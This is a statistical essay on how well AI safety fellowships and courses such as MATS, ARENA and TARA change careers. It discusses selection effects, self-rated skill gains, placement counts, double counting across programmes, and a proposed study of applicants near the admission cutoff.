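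This also makes the stable averages in the last column harder to interpret. They come from MATS's *C4 — Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* and cover a period when MATS moved from letting each stream review its own applicants to a partly central review in cohort 9.0. The analyst saw no clear jump in quality, but from cohort 8.0 to 9.0 the mean rating rose by 0.36, about a third of the typical spread between fellows, and the share of fellows rated at least eight rose from 25% to 40%. Better selection could explain these increases, but so could different mentors with more generous standards.

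### Range restriction

MATS has performance ratings only for people it admitted, which weakens any correlation it can measure between application scores and performance. This effect, called range restriction, occurs when only people with high scores are observed. A school that admits only pupils who score at least 95 out of 100 on an entrance exam would have the same problem. Among everyone who sat the exam, scores might be an excellent guide to who would cope with the lessons. But the admitted pupils' scores run only from 95 to 100, and a difference of two marks is mostly luck, so a teacher who looked only at these pupils would decide that the exam was useless.

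The size of the effect can be calculated. Let x be an applicant's score and y the rating they would get as a fellow, each measured in standard deviations from the average applicant. If the correlation among all applicants is 0.5, then

y = 0.5x + e,

where e is everything the score misses. The variance of x is 1, and the variance of e is 0.75. Now suppose that the programme takes the top 5% of scores and that scores follow a bell curve. The variance of x among those admitted falls to about 0.14, but the variance of e stays at 0.75. The correlation among fellows is then

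0.5 × √0.14 / √(0.25 × 0.14 + 0.75) ≈ 0.21.

A score that explained 25% of the variation in performance among applicants would explain about 4% among fellows, which is a correlation of about 0.2. With 70 fellows, the margin of error on a correlation is about 0.24, so MATS could easily measure a correlation of zero.

The example exaggerates the problem for the coding test, because MATS never admitted people on that score alone. A second distortion probably matters more. Applicants admitted despite weak coding scores must have had other strengths, such as a strong publication record or obvious commitment, and these may have earned them good ratings later. Among the people admitted, weak coding then goes with strengths elsewhere, which lowers the correlation between coding scores and later ratings and can make it negative. The commitment ratings fit this account. In all three cohorts, people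 with higher coding scores tended to get lower commitment ratings, with correlations of −0.29, −0.33 and −0.14.

Neither distortion could plausibly hide a strong relationship. If coding test scores correlated at 0.5 with ratings among all applicants, the correlation among three cohorts of fellows should still have been clearly positive. A true correlation of 0.1 or 0.2 could easily have disappeared. The coding test is therefore probably a weak guide to how fellows perform, but these data aren't enough to conclude that it is worthless.

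### Two checks from outside MATS

In *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* (2023), AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan argued that judgements of newcomers are unreliable. In an appendix, an anonymous senior researcher rated 60 people they had met before 2021, all of whom were junior at the time and already motivated by AI safety. The researcher scored how promising each person had seemed when they met and how promising they seemed at the time of rating, on a ten-point scale. The average rating hardly changed (+0.05), but the standard deviation of the change was 1.37 points, and most ratings fell between 5 and 8. The two people who looked best at the time of rating had originally seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average".

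The correlation between the first impressions and the second ratings depends on how spread out the ratings were. It would be about 0.58 if both sets had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, but only 0.06 if it was 1 point. The researcher also gave the first ratings from memory, years later, so hindsight may have brought them closer to the second. But this group hadn't passed through any one programme's admissions, so range restriction is a smaller worry than at MATS.

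Yale's effective altruism group, part of a movement that looks for the most effective ways to help others, tested whether its admissions interviews for an introductory discussion programme predicted how involved participants later became. Interviewers scored applicants from 1 to 5 on six criteria, and the group admitted the top 15 or so. It later ranked the participants by involvement, from those who had dropped out to those who had gone on to run the group. In four cohorts from 2019 and 2020, the correlations between interview scores and later involvement were −0.23, 0.10, 0.01 and −0.07. Discouraged by these results, the organisers planned to admit everyone above a basic standard.

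Range restriction can't explain all of this result, because the group interviewed only 22 people in the two spring cohorts and admitted most of them. But each cohort had 17 fellows or fewer, so the results are very imprecise. The interval for spring 2020 runs from −0.67 to 0.66, which is compatible with interviews that worked very well or very badly.

The Yale organisers also knew of only about three rejected applicants who had become involved in the group, and those three had reapplied and completed the programme. So interview scores didn't predict differences among fellows, but fellows became far more involved than rejected applicants. This may be because the programme drew fellows in or because rejection discouraged the other applicants. Chan had spoken to a few people who gave up on AI safety after MATS or another programme rejected them.

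### Weak prediction and the selection effect

A programme can be bad at predicting which of its fellows will do best and still have a large selection effect. Suppose that MATS combined everything it knew about each applicant into one judgement and admitted the top 5%, and that this judgement had a correlation of only 0.3 with how strongly each person was already heading for an AI safety career. If 35% of the rejected applicants entered the field, as in the earlier example, then on the same bell-curve assumption about 61% of the fellows would have done so without the programme, a selection effect of 26 percentage points.

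In the same example, the correlation among the fellows themselves would be about 0.12. An analyst with data on 70 fellows couldn't distinguish that from zero and might conclude that the judgement carried no information. An applicant at the 95.5th percentile, just above the cutoff, would also be only about one percentage point more likely to have an AI safety career than one at the 94.5th, just below it.

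Similarly, total application scores didn't predict how involved fellows became at the London School of Economics' effective altruism group, which rejected about 60% of applicants to its introductory programme. Admitted applicants were 35% more likely than rejected ones to engage with the group, but the difference vanished once the organisers controlled for application scores. The samples were small and the data covered only the weeks of the programme, so this is weak evidence about the long run.

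The MATS data suggest that its fellows differ from most rejected applicants in ability. In MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?*, application data predicted who would publish after the programme with an AUC between 0.72 and 0.78 in four cohorts. These figures somewhat overstate the accuracy, because the analyst again tested each formula on the people used to fit it, and one cohort had only 21 people. In the two most recent cohorts, the strongest predictor was the reviewers' score for the applicant's earlier publications. People who had already published tended to publish again, so some of the papers that alumni attribute to MATS reflect ability they already had when they applied.

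Fellows also differ in motivation. MATS asked its summer 2026 applicants to rank the risks from AI and scored how closely each answer matched its own ranking. According to MATS's *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, streams ranked 3.8% of the lowest-scoring fifth and 15.1% of the highest. This is a rough measure of motivation, because an applicant can agree with MATS about the risks without being committed to working on them. Persistence is a better sign. MATS found that streams ranked 15.2% of people who had applied before and 6.2% of first-time applicants. The gap remained in the last stage, at 25.9% against 14.6%.

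All of these comparisons are among applicants, so they don't measure self-selection. The applicants most like the fellows are probably those who narrowly missed selection, such as those on the summer 2026 waiting list.

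## ARENA: skill ratings before and after a five-week course

The MATS data compare applicants with one another. The ARENA data compare each participant's ratings before and after the five-week course, which deals with part of the selection problem. Talent, education and years of coding experience hardly change in five weeks, so they can't account for a change in someone's ratings. But people can also learn in that time without a course, and they can change how they judge themselves.

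ARENA 8.0 ran in London from 25 May to 26 June 2026. Of the 27 people who started, 26 finished. The 26 rated their own skills from 1 (complete beginner) to 10 (complete expert) just before the course and again on the last day. They also estimated how long they would have needed to reach the same level on their own. The table shows the averages ARENA reported.

| Subject (one week each) | Rating before | Rating after | Change | Weeks needed alone |
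|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks (optional) | 5.7 | 8.0 | +2.3 | 2.6 |
| Interpretability | 3.7 | 6.4 | +2.7 | 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.0 | 6.0 | +3.0 | 3.3 |
| Evaluations | 3.7 | 7.3 | +3.6 | 1.3 |

Ratings rose in each of ARENA 5.0, ARENA 6.0 and ARENA 7.0, by 2.4 to 3.3 points for interpretability, 2.6 to 3.2 for reinforcement learning and 2.8 to 3.6 for evaluations.

ARENA also asked participants in the 2026 summer cohort how confident they were that they could build two standard kinds of reinforcement learning agent. Their ratings rose from 3.3 to 7.9 for one and from 2.9 to 7.6 for the other, much more than for the subject as a whole. Someone who has just built an agent knows they can do it, but also knows how much of the field a week of study left out. The task ratings are probably better evidence, because participants had recently tried the tasks and either succeeded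 or failed.

Hardly anyone learns to build a reinforcement learning agent in five weeks without trying to, so most of the gain must have come from deliberate study. The course may not account for all of it, though. A before-and-after comparison measures how much participants' skill rose during the course, while the effect of the course is the difference between their skill at the end and the skill they would have had by then without it. The two are equal only if participants would otherwise have learned nothing.

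The last two rows of the table show that a larger rise in ratings does not always mean more time saved. Ratings rose most for evaluations, but participants also thought it would have taken them the least time to learn alone, at nine days. ARENA acknowledged that participants felt they could have learned much of that week's material independently. Ratings rose less for reinforcement learning, which participants thought would have taken them more than three weeks to learn alone.

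### Ratings on a moving scale

Participants may also judge themselves differently by the end. Suppose a participant's true skill is s₀ at the start and s₁ at the end, and that they overrate themselves by b₀ at the start and b₁ at the end (negative numbers mean that they underrate themselves). The change in their rating is then

(s₁ − s₀) + (b₁ − b₀).

If someone rates themselves two points too high both before and after the course, the error cancels when one rating is subtracted from the other. The measured change is wrong if the course changes how much people overrate themselves, and a course that shows them how much there is to know may well do that.

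Some participants in ARENA 6.0 thought their first ratings were too high, and their measured gains therefore too small, because they had since discovered gaps in their skills. For the next two cohorts, ARENA asked participants on the last day how accurate their first ratings had been. In ARENA 7.0, roughly equal numbers said too high, too low and about right. In ARENA 8.0, most said about right, a "significant minority" said too low, and only two said too high. If those answers are correct, the gains in the table are, on average, slightly too large.

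Differences between cohorts are another reason for caution. The 8.0 participants rated themselves lower at the start than the 7.0 participants, at 3.0 against 4.0 for reinforcement learning and 3.7 against 4.5 for evaluations, even though the course had become harder to get into. ARENA didn't take this as a sign of a weaker cohort, and suggested that the many doctoral students from other fields were especially conscious of what they had yet to learn. After the 7.0 course it had been more willing to accept the ratings, noting that the high ones fitted its impression of a "particularly high-powered" cohort. Both explanations could be right, but if ratings depend this much on participants' modesty, a three-point rise is hard to interpret.

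ARENA could reduce the problem by asking participants on the last day to rate both their current skill and, in hindsight, their skill on the first day, so that both ratings are on the same scale. However, participants who want to feel that they spent the five weeks well might rate their earlier skill too low.

A test would measure learning better than self-ratings. ARENA already uses a coding test to select applicants, but it doesn't publish test scores from before and after the course. After the 2023 course, O'Rourke and McDougall proposed in *ARENA 2.0* to measure learning by some method other than self-report, and to mark final projects for depth of understanding, originality and engineering skill. The reports on the cohorts since 2024 still rely on surveys.

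Even a perfect test of ARENA's participants would not measure people who didn't take the course. No alignment fellowship has published results for such a comparison group, so the only evidence of what the participants would have learned elsewhere comes from their own guesses.

### Learning the same material alone

The guesses in the last column of the table add up to 9.6 weeks, compared with four weeks of teaching (the fifth week was for projects). The totals for the four previous cohorts were similar, between 9.3 and 10.8 weeks. If the guesses are accurate, the course saved each person in this cohort 5.6 weeks, or nearly three years of full-time study across all 26 participants.

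ARENA publishes its curriculum online for anyone to use, and it asked its 2024 cohort how long the content would take them to learn without the course but with access to those materials. The estimates therefore measure what the lectures, teaching assistants, other participants and office added to the exercises. ARENA's total effect on its participants' skills could be larger, because the exercises would not exist without ARENA.

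The estimates of how many weeks the material would take to learn alone also assume that people would finish it, so they are wrong for anyone who would have given up. One participant in ARENA 8.0 said the course wasn't that much faster than studying alone, and that its main benefit was that "it provided the structure and motivation for it to actually happen." A participant in ARENA 5.0 had tried the material at home and lost momentum after the first week.

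TARA, the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator, asked the question that ARENA left out. It is a 14-week course for people who can't leave a job or a degree, and it uses ARENA's curriculum with permission. Participants meet in person on Saturdays to work through the exercises in pairs with a remote teaching assistant. They also study alone during the week, for an average of three hours and 25 minutes in the first cohort. That cohort met in Sydney and Melbourne from March to May 2025. TARA admitted 21 of its 46 applicants based on their written applications, and 19 finished the course.

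According to TARA, the 19 respondents put their chance of completing ARENA's curriculum alone at 41.8% on average, and nine put it at 30% or lower. If the average is right, about eight of the 19 would have completed it alone.

There are several reasons not to take the 11 literally. TARA had no time for reinforcement learning, which ARENA's participants thought was the slowest subject to learn alone, so the two groups were comparing different things. Finishing TARA required only attending ten of the 14 Saturdays and doing a project. People who have just finished a course with others may also underestimate their own persistence. The 11 might have joined another course, or learned the material later in a job that required it.

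Still, the figure changes how to interpret ARENA's 9.6 weeks. The course saves five or six weeks for someone who would have finished without it, but it could determine whether someone who would have given up gains the skills at all. If ARENA's 26 participants had the same chance of finishing as TARA's, 11 would be in the first group and 15 in the second. The second group is probably smaller, since ARENA's participants could clear five weeks for full-time study and eight of them came from AI safety work or another fellowship. ARENA calls structure and motivation a key part of what its in-person courses add, but its surveys don't measure how many people would have given up without them.

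### Jobs at the end of the course

ARENA also aims to speed up its participants' careers, and reports how many have a full-time job in AI safety on the last day of the course. The table gives the figures for five cohorts.

| Cohort | Participants | Confirmed full-time safety jobs | Did the offers predate the course? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 (autumn 2024) | 33 | 4 | Not stated |
| 5.0 (spring 2025) | 28 | 8 | Mostly |
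| 6.0 (autumn 2025) | 27 | 4 | Not stated |
| 7.0 (winter 2026) | 29 | None reported | – |
| 8.0 (summer 2026) | 26 | 6 | All |

If "mostly" means at least five of the eight, at least 11 of these 22 jobs had nothing to do with what people learned on the course, and at most 11 offers among 143 participants could have come during it. Some of the four offers in ARENA 6.0 probably didn't come during the course either, because ARENA describes the participants as having offers "to pursue (or to continue pursuing)" work in the field.

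ARENA measures skill gains by subtracting first-day ratings from last-day ratings, but it doesn't do the same for jobs. For ARENA 8.0, the gain in jobs would have been zero, since the same six people had jobs lined up on both days. Yet ARENA lists the six offers among outcomes that it calls "an exceptional return into the AI safety talent pool", and mentions only in a footnote and a parenthesis that they came before the course.

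It also calls the two participants who entered hiring processes through the course "counterfactual placements", though neither had been placed yet. Other cohorts had similar cases, with one hiring process in ARENA 7.0 and at least two, plus a part-time job, in 6.0. All of these depend on participants' own accounts of where an opportunity came from.

People who came to ARENA 5.0 with job offers mostly wanted the course to make them better at the jobs they were about to start. The course might have improved their work a good deal without adding anyone to the field, and counting jobs could not measure that improvement.

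ARENA's other measure of career effect is participants' confidence that AI safety is the right field for them. Participants in 8.0 rated this at 7.4 before the course and 8.7 after it, which ARENA pointed out was a bigger rise than the 0.4 points in 7.0. But the 7.0 cohort also finished at 8.7, so the rise was bigger in 8.0 only because its participants started out less confident. Feeling more confident on the last day of an enjoyable course also doesn't mean that someone will go on to a career in the field.

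The skill ratings are more credible evidence of the course's effect than the career figures. In five weeks, few things besides the course could have taught people to build a transformer (the type of neural network behind current language models), and participants rated themselves soon after trying. Careers take longer to change and depend on many more things. People also tend to apply to ARENA when they are trying to move into AI safety, so many would have been closer to a job five weeks later even without the course.

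### What happened to participants later

A longer follow-up would help, if only to count the jobs participants get after the course ends. In 2023, O'Rourke and McDougall planned to contact participants about six months after the course to ask whether it had helped them get hired and whether they used its skills at work. By the time they wrote, OpenAI had hired one participant, and several had gone on to a research fellowship in Cambridge. The reports on cohorts 4.0 to 8.0 don't follow participants past the last day. ARENA's call for applications for 7.0 (2025) lists places where alumni have gone, including MATS, LASR Labs, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, but not how many went to each.

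*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an analysis of 647 alumni of fellowships other than ARENA, found that seven had gone directly between ARENA and MATS. This can't give a placement rate for ARENA, because the data exclude people who went straight from the course into a job or back to software engineering.

TARA has followed its participants for longer. At the end of the first course, one had a place on a research programme and three had part-time AI safety roles, which TARA credits directly to their projects. *Zac Broeren's Quick Takes* (Broeren, 2026) reports that a year after the 2025 course, nine of the 15 graduates TARA had tracked (60%) had obtained a fellowship or a role in AI safety. If all 15 are among the 19 who finished, the share for all finishers is between 47% (9 of 19) and 68% (13 of 19), depending on what the other four did. These bounds are much narrower than those for MATS's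 surveys because TARA lost track of fewer people.

The increase between the two dates suggests that ARENA's last-day counts miss most of the jobs its participants eventually get. It is weaker evidence of a training effect. TARA admitted nearly half its applicants without an interview, so its admissions process can explain less of the result than ARENA's could. Self-selection could still explain a lot, since participants were willing to give up 14 Saturdays and pay a deposit of 150 Australian dollars. The 60% also counts a place on another fellowship as a success, which suits a course meant to prepare people for programmes like MATS but leaves open whether they will end up working in the field. There is no matching figure for the 25 applicants TARA rejected.

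## The careers of 647 alumni of nine fellowships, traced on LinkedIn

A longer follow-up doesn't need a programme's cooperation, because many former fellows list their jobs on LinkedIn. Christopher Clay, a mathematics student at Bristol, used the site to trace 647 alumni of nine fellowships. He collected the data in the summer of 2025 and posted the results, *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, on the Effective Altruism Forum on 2 January 2026. A later audit of fellowships dates the post to January 2024, but the forum's archive lists it under 2026.

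Clay picked programmes that he thought could lead straight into a job, and admits that the choice was somewhat arbitrary. SPAR, ARENA and AI Safety Camp aren't among the nine, though some of the 647 had attended them. MATS alumni make up a third of the sample. Several of the other fellowships focus on AI governance, the laws, policies and institutions that should control AI. The table shows how many alumni Clay traced from each fellowship, and how many of them had done another fellowship before or after it.

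| Fellowship | Field | Alumni traced | Another fellowship before | Another fellowship after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | Mostly technical research | 218 | 33 (15.1%) | 15 (6.9%) |
| GovAI | Governance research | 118 | 15 (12.7%) | 12 (10.2%) |
| ERA | Technical and governance research | 84 | 8 (9.5%) | 17 (20.2%) |
| Pivotal | Technical and governance research | 67 | 8 (11.9%) | 10 (14.9%) |
| Talos Network | European AI policy | 62 | 11 (17.7%) | 12 (19.4%) |
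| Apart | Technical research | 52 | 6 (11.5%) | 9 (17.3%) |
| PIBBSS | Research, aimed at people with doctorates | 31 | 5 (16.1%) | 3 (9.7%) |
| Tarbell | Journalism about AI | 21 | 1 (4.8%) | 0 |
| IAPS | AI policy | 12 | 4 (33.3%) | 0 |
| All | | 647 | 80 (12.4%) | 72 (11.1%) |

The nine rows add up to 665 people, 18 more than the total, presumably because some people did two of the nine fellowships and were counted twice. But 18 is too few, because Clay's list of the most common pairs of fellowships includes 43 moves between two of the nine. Nine of those moves were between GovAI and IAPS, although the table records only four IAPS alumni as having done any other fellowship. The rows must be missing some people, and the small rows are unreliable.

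### Repeat fellowships

Of the 647 alumni, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. The number who did one before and the number who did one after add up to 152, so 13 people did both.

Among MATS alumni, 33 had done another fellowship beforehand and 15 did one afterwards. For ERA, the numbers were 8 and 17. If the order were random, a split at least as uneven as MATS's would occur about one time in 70, and one at least as uneven as ERA's about one time in nine, so ERA's pattern could be luck. MATS seems to come late in the sequence, which fits how its organisers think of it. Kidd's post *AI safety undervalues founders* describes ARENA and MATS as "second-stage programs" that can keep their standards high however many people earlier programmes bring in.

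The most common pairs of fellowships were MATS with SPAR and GovAI with ERA, at 13 people each. Clay counted moves in either direction, but most of the 13 in the MATS and SPAR pair probably went from SPAR to MATS, since SPAR is part-time and easier to enter.

Clay thought it inefficient that more than a tenth of alumni went on to another fellowship. Some people who replied to his post disagreed. One compared it to students doing several internships before they graduate, and another argued that some people need six months of funding and mentorship to change careers where others need three. According to one reply, an average of about 10% of each MATS cohort have done MATS before. Clay's table doesn't count them as repeaters unless they also attended a different programme.

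A second fellowship doesn't clearly show whether the first one helped. An ERA alumnus who goes on to MATS may have failed to find a job, or may have got into MATS because of what they did at ERA.

The 11.1% also underestimates how many will eventually do another fellowship, because Clay's sample includes people who were still in the programme when he found them.

### Alumni who don't list the fellowship

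Clay could only find people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, and he estimates that they make up between a third and a half of all alumni. Based on the programmes' own totals, the share seems to vary by programme. He found 218 MATS alumni, 49% of the 446 fellows MATS had by January 2026, or about 63% if nobody from the summer 2025 cohort had yet added the fellowship to their profile. He found 84 ERA alumni, at most 42% of the total, which ERA's *Alumni outcomes* puts at more than 200.

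People who left the field have less reason to list the fellowship, because it means little to employers outside AI safety. A few senior researchers may also have removed it to get fewer messages from strangers. The person who suggested this in a reply thought that people leaving the field was the likelier explanation.

Clay found that around 80% of the people he traced were working in AI safety. This matches the share MATS reports for its pre-2025 alumni, but the match is weak confirmation because a third of Clay's sample came from MATS and both figures could be biased in the same direction. Clay was encouraged by the match, though he agreed with a sceptical reader that it would be surprising if every fellowship kept as many people in the field as MATS.

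The formula for missing survey answers, pr + q(1 − r), also applies here, with r as the share of alumni Clay traced. If he traced half of them, the share of all alumni working in AI safety is between 40% and 90%. If he traced a third, it is between 27% and 93%. If untraced alumni were half as likely as traced alumni to work in AI safety, the overall share would be 60% with half traced and 53% with a third traced.

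These limits assume that Clay classified everyone correctly, but he described the results as roughly right at best. He extracted the data with AI tools and then decided by eye who worked in AI safety. When a reader asked for his definition, he said he hadn't had a formal one. If he counted everyone on a second fellowship as working in the field, for example, some of the 80% had not yet found a job.

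Clay also estimated that 4.5% of the sample, around 30 people, worked at frontier labs outside the safety teams. MATS's 2024 survey had found a similar share of alumni, 3.7%, working on AI capabilities, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. Clay's could include lawyers and recruiters at a lab, as well as safety researchers whose profiles don't name their team. It also leaves out anyone who joined a lab and dropped the fellowship from their profile. Even if the share is small, a fellowship that helped a few strong engineers build more powerful models might do harm that a count of placements doesn't measure.

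Missing entries also affect the repeat figures, and Clay warns that people are less likely to list junior programmes than senior ones. If alumni listed each fellowship with a 50% chance, independently of the others, the true share of MATS alumni with another fellowship would be about 41% rather than 20.6%, because someone Clay found through MATS would show any other fellowship only half the time. The true share is probably much closer to 21%, since someone who lists one fellowship will usually list them all. Even so, Clay's conclusion that fellowships mostly recruit people who haven't done one before is less certain than the 12.4% makes it look.

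### One career in several alumni records

If someone does SPAR, then MATS, and then takes a job at a safety organisation, MATS would count them in its placement rate. SPAR could count them too, since it lists full-time and part-time AI safety roles among its past participants' outcomes. Both statements would be true, but a reader who added the two programmes' successes together would count one person twice.

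Clay's data allow a rough estimate of this error. If 80% of the 647 alumni work in AI safety, that is about 520 people. If the 139 who did more than one fellowship did exactly two each, and were as likely as the others to stay in the field, the nine fellowships together could claim about 630 successes, or 21% too many. Anyone who did three fellowships would push the figure higher.

The programmes' own pages show how two fellowships could count the same person. ERA names 27 alumni who work on risks from AI and lists four of them at GovAI, which runs another of the fellowships. (ERA's list is a little out of date, because it puts one alumna at GovAI while her profile on the same page has her at Microsoft.) Pivotal's *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* also lists GovAI among the places its alumni have gone. If any of these people were GovAI fellows before they became staff, GovAI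 could count them too. In an earlier post about its alumni's careers, ERA said it didn't intend the post as proof of its impact.

Better data could list each person once and so remove the double counting, but it is harder to know how much credit each programme deserves. *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* argues that when several organisations were each necessary for a result, the whole result is each one's counterfactual impact, so these impacts should not be added up. If a researcher would have left the field without SPAR, and also without MATS, each programme has an effect of one researcher, and the two together also have an effect of one. Even if the people Kairos placed had come across no other programme before SPAR, a programme they joined afterwards may have been just as necessary.

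Readers of the post preferred the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that divides the credit so that it adds up to the total. It averages each programme's contribution over every order in which the programmes could have been added. If the researcher needed both SPAR and MATS, each programme gets half the credit, because it adds nothing when it comes first and one researcher when it comes second. They also get half each if either programme would have been enough, because then whichever comes first adds one researcher and the other adds nothing.

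Both cases get the same split of credit but call for opposite decisions. Closing SPAR loses a researcher if both programmes were necessary, but not if either would have been enough. The post makes a similar objection to dividing credit. Someone who could rescue a project worth $1 billion by adding $2 would refuse if they expected only a billionth of the credit, because their share would be worth $1.

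Its critics also had a fair point. In one of their examples, two donors with $1,000 each can jointly fund a project worth 15 units of benefit, or separately fund two projects worth 10 each. If each takes full credit for the joint project, both prefer it, and the world gets 15 units instead of 20. The post's defender answered that donors who reasoned correctly would coordinate. The critic agreed in theory but doubted that organisations do so in practice. Funders of fellowships face the same problem. If one funder pays for a researcher's place at SPAR and another pays for the same person's place at MATS, each can believe that its own grant produced the researcher, when the full cost was that of both places.

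### Comparing placement rates between programmes

Someone choosing between two fellowships, or a funder with one grant to give, might simply compare their placement rates. In the notation used earlier, with T for the training effect, the difference between programmes A and B is

rate of A − rate of B = (T of A − T of B) + (E[Y0 | admitted to A] − E[Y0 | admitted to B]).

The second bracket depends on whom each fellowship admitted. If 60% of A's fellows and 25% of B's would have entered the field anyway, and A adds 20 percentage points while B adds 35, then A's rate is 80% and B's is 60%. A looks 20 points better even though its effect is 15 points smaller.

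Kidd made a comparison of this kind in a debate about MATS's admissions on the forum LessWrong. SPAR had accepted around 300 people in its latest round, about three times as many as MATS, and he was willing to bet that their average research impact was significantly lower. He added that there might be plenty of confounders, meaning other differences between the two groups that could produce the gap. He would probably win the bet, but he could win it even if SPAR improved people's research as much as MATS did.

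MATS and SPAR also draw on some of the same applicants. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) describes spending 22 hours on an application that MATS rejected. SPAR also rejected yeedrag at first, which surprised two mentors who had interviewed yeedrag. The rejection came from a misunderstanding of how selection worked, and yeedrag ended up taking part. The post puts SPAR's acceptance rate that round at about 18%. SPAR's alumni therefore include at least one person whom MATS turned down, and some MATS alumni had already trained at SPAR. Some of what looks like good selection by MATS may be the effect of SPAR's training.

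Comparing cohorts of one programme over time has the same problem. According to Kidd, MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. If later cohorts have better careers, stricter admissions could explain the difference even if the programme did not improve.

Fellows' experience varies even more across the nine fellowships in Clay's data. Pivotal has taken fellows ranging from an 18-year-old undergraduate to a software engineer with 20 years of experience. The fellowships in GovAI's *Winter Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* are for people early in their careers and for established professionals new to AI governance. One of the senior fellows in IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* had been a Principal Deputy Assistant Secretary of the US Army. Going on to work in AI policy is quite a different step for a senior official than for an undergraduate, and the official probably needs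 less help to take it.

The programmes also differ in length. The Tarbell Fellowship lasts a year and includes nine months at a major newsroom, according to AISTR's *Newsletter 20*. A survey halfway through that year would show nearly all its fellows working as journalists, because Tarbell had placed them in newsrooms. Fellows from a nine-week programme with the same start date would already have been looking for jobs for months.

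## Why no fellowship has published a comparison group, and a proposed study of near misses

Clay's data show where fellows went, but not where they would have gone without a fellowship. When he posted his results, he called that second question "The Golden Egg" and asked for people to work on it. *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) reports that nobody seems to have done so. Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety and had no stake in any of the programmes, audited what 17 of them publish about their results. She proposed a study using records she believes they already have.

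### What the programmes publish

The 17 include MATS, ARENA, LASR Labs, ERA, AI Safety Camp and Anthropic's fellowship. Kairos appears under its own name and again through three programmes it runs (SPAR, Pathfinder and the Global Challenges Project), so the 17 are not all separate organisations. Thomas-Walters used AI tools to search for the programmes' claims and then checked each figure against the live page.

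The table shows her counts. The last column covers ML4Good, which runs short AI safety bootcamps and was not one of the 17. An ML4Good staff member commented under the audit that it had nudged the organization into publishing its impact assessment, and listed the assessment's contents.

| What the programme publishes | Programmes out of 17 | ML4Good |
|---|---|---|
| A comparison group or a follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 | No, but planned for its next cohort |
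| The response rate of the survey behind its results | 2 | Yes |
| The full cost per outcome, including overheads | 1 | Yes |
| Outcome measures fixed before a cohort began | 0 | No, but fixed before its alumni survey |
| Caveats beside the headline figure | 2 | Yes |

No other programme said in that discussion that it had published more. Programmes that mention the counterfactual, such as MATS and ARENA, rely on asking their own participants about it.

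Thomas-Walters found that the strongest claims tend to appear in the least detailed documents. LASR Labs gives its 90% placement rate only in recruitment posts, and the Talos Fellowship gives its 70% rate (58 of 83 alumni) only in an appeal for donations. Neither has published an impact report. Talos does give the numbers behind its percentage, while MATS leaves such numbers out of its calls for applications. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety and has raised $35 million, reports that 25% of its graduates land impactful roles within six months. It doesn't define an impactful role, say how many graduates it counted, or describe its method.

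AI Safety Camp spends between $60,000 and $300,000 a year and has never had a grant from a major funder. It is the only one of the 17 that commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full, including its least favorable estimate. The assessors warned that the camp attracts people already interested in AI safety, so some of those who seemed to break into research through it might have done so without it.

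There is little evidence for Thomas-Walters's conclusion that the programmes with the most money share the fewest details. Kidd replied that MATS has the most money of any programme and tries to share a lot of data, and Thomas-Walters herself calls MATS one of the most transparent programmes in the audit. She is also slightly unfair to Kairos, which she says raised $50 million on a retrospective that looked at around 80 people. Those 80 are the people Kairos found in full-time AI safety roles, so it must have looked at more. Kairos did call the retrospective "shallow".

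### Why the comparison groups are missing

Thomas-Walters's charitable explanation is that most of the programmes last less than six months, and the people who run them generally have no evaluation training or spare time. Some organisers also think the question can't be answered. Jamie Bernardi, who ran BlueDot's AI safety course, wrote in 2024 that people take such a course because the topic already interests them, so the organisers will never know which of the participants' later steps the course caused.

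Kidd's explanation has more to do with incentives. He believes AI Safety Camp commissioned its assessment because its fundraising had largely failed, and that better-funded organisations had little reason to do the same. ML4Good's experience fits this account. It wrote its impact assessment for a funding application and published it only after the audit drew attention to the gap.

Funders may also have unpublished evidence. Kidd says that Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, has made several highly detailed investigations of MATS's impact and never released them. He expects that it has done the same for its other large grantees. But outsiders can't tell whether the investigations followed up rejected applicants. One critic also pointed out that a grantmaker compares the grants on offer, which is different from measuring how much one programme changes careers.

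Kidd thought the funder's investigations might even be better than an independent analysis. The intended benefit is a lower risk of catastrophe, which nobody can observe in the near term, and researchers still disagree about whether some well-known safety techniques have helped or done harm. An evaluator who didn't understand these disputes could easily measure the wrong thing. Kidd agreed that a capable independent team would be preferable and said he would fund one if he had no conflict of interest, but he doubted there were enough people to staff it. His critic replied that impact analysis is a separate skill from understanding AI safety, and that evaluators can use complicated criteria as long as they write them down before the study starts.

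Kidd's worry is reasonable if the question is whether a fellow's research makes AI safer. Checking whether someone has a job in the field takes much less expertise, and the programmes already advertise that outcome.

Another commenter thought that the programmes plainly work and should spend the money on improving them, guided by a short-term metric and feedback from participants. But participants can rate a programme well even when it fails. NextBillion, a website about business and development, describes an advisory service that most users rated well, although a randomised trial found that it had failed in its main aim of teaching farmers better practices.

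### A study of applicants near the cutoff

Thomas-Walters proposes a regression discontinuity, which estimates a programme's effect by comparing applicants just above and just below an admission cutoff. Social scientists have used this design to study research grants and a start-up accelerator. Suppose a programme scores applicants out of 100 and admits everyone who scores at least 70. Applicants who score 69 and 71 are probably about equally promising, but only the one with 71 gets the training. If applicants just above the cutoff are much more likely than those just below it to work in AI safety later, the programme is the likely cause.

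With s for the score and c for the cutoff, the effect at the cutoff is

E[Y | s just above c] − E[Y | s just below c],

where Y is 1 if the person works in AI safety on the follow-up date and 0 if not. Very few people score exactly at the cutoff, so the analyst usually takes everyone within a certain distance of it, fits one line to the outcomes on each side, and measures the vertical gap between the lines where they meet the cutoff.

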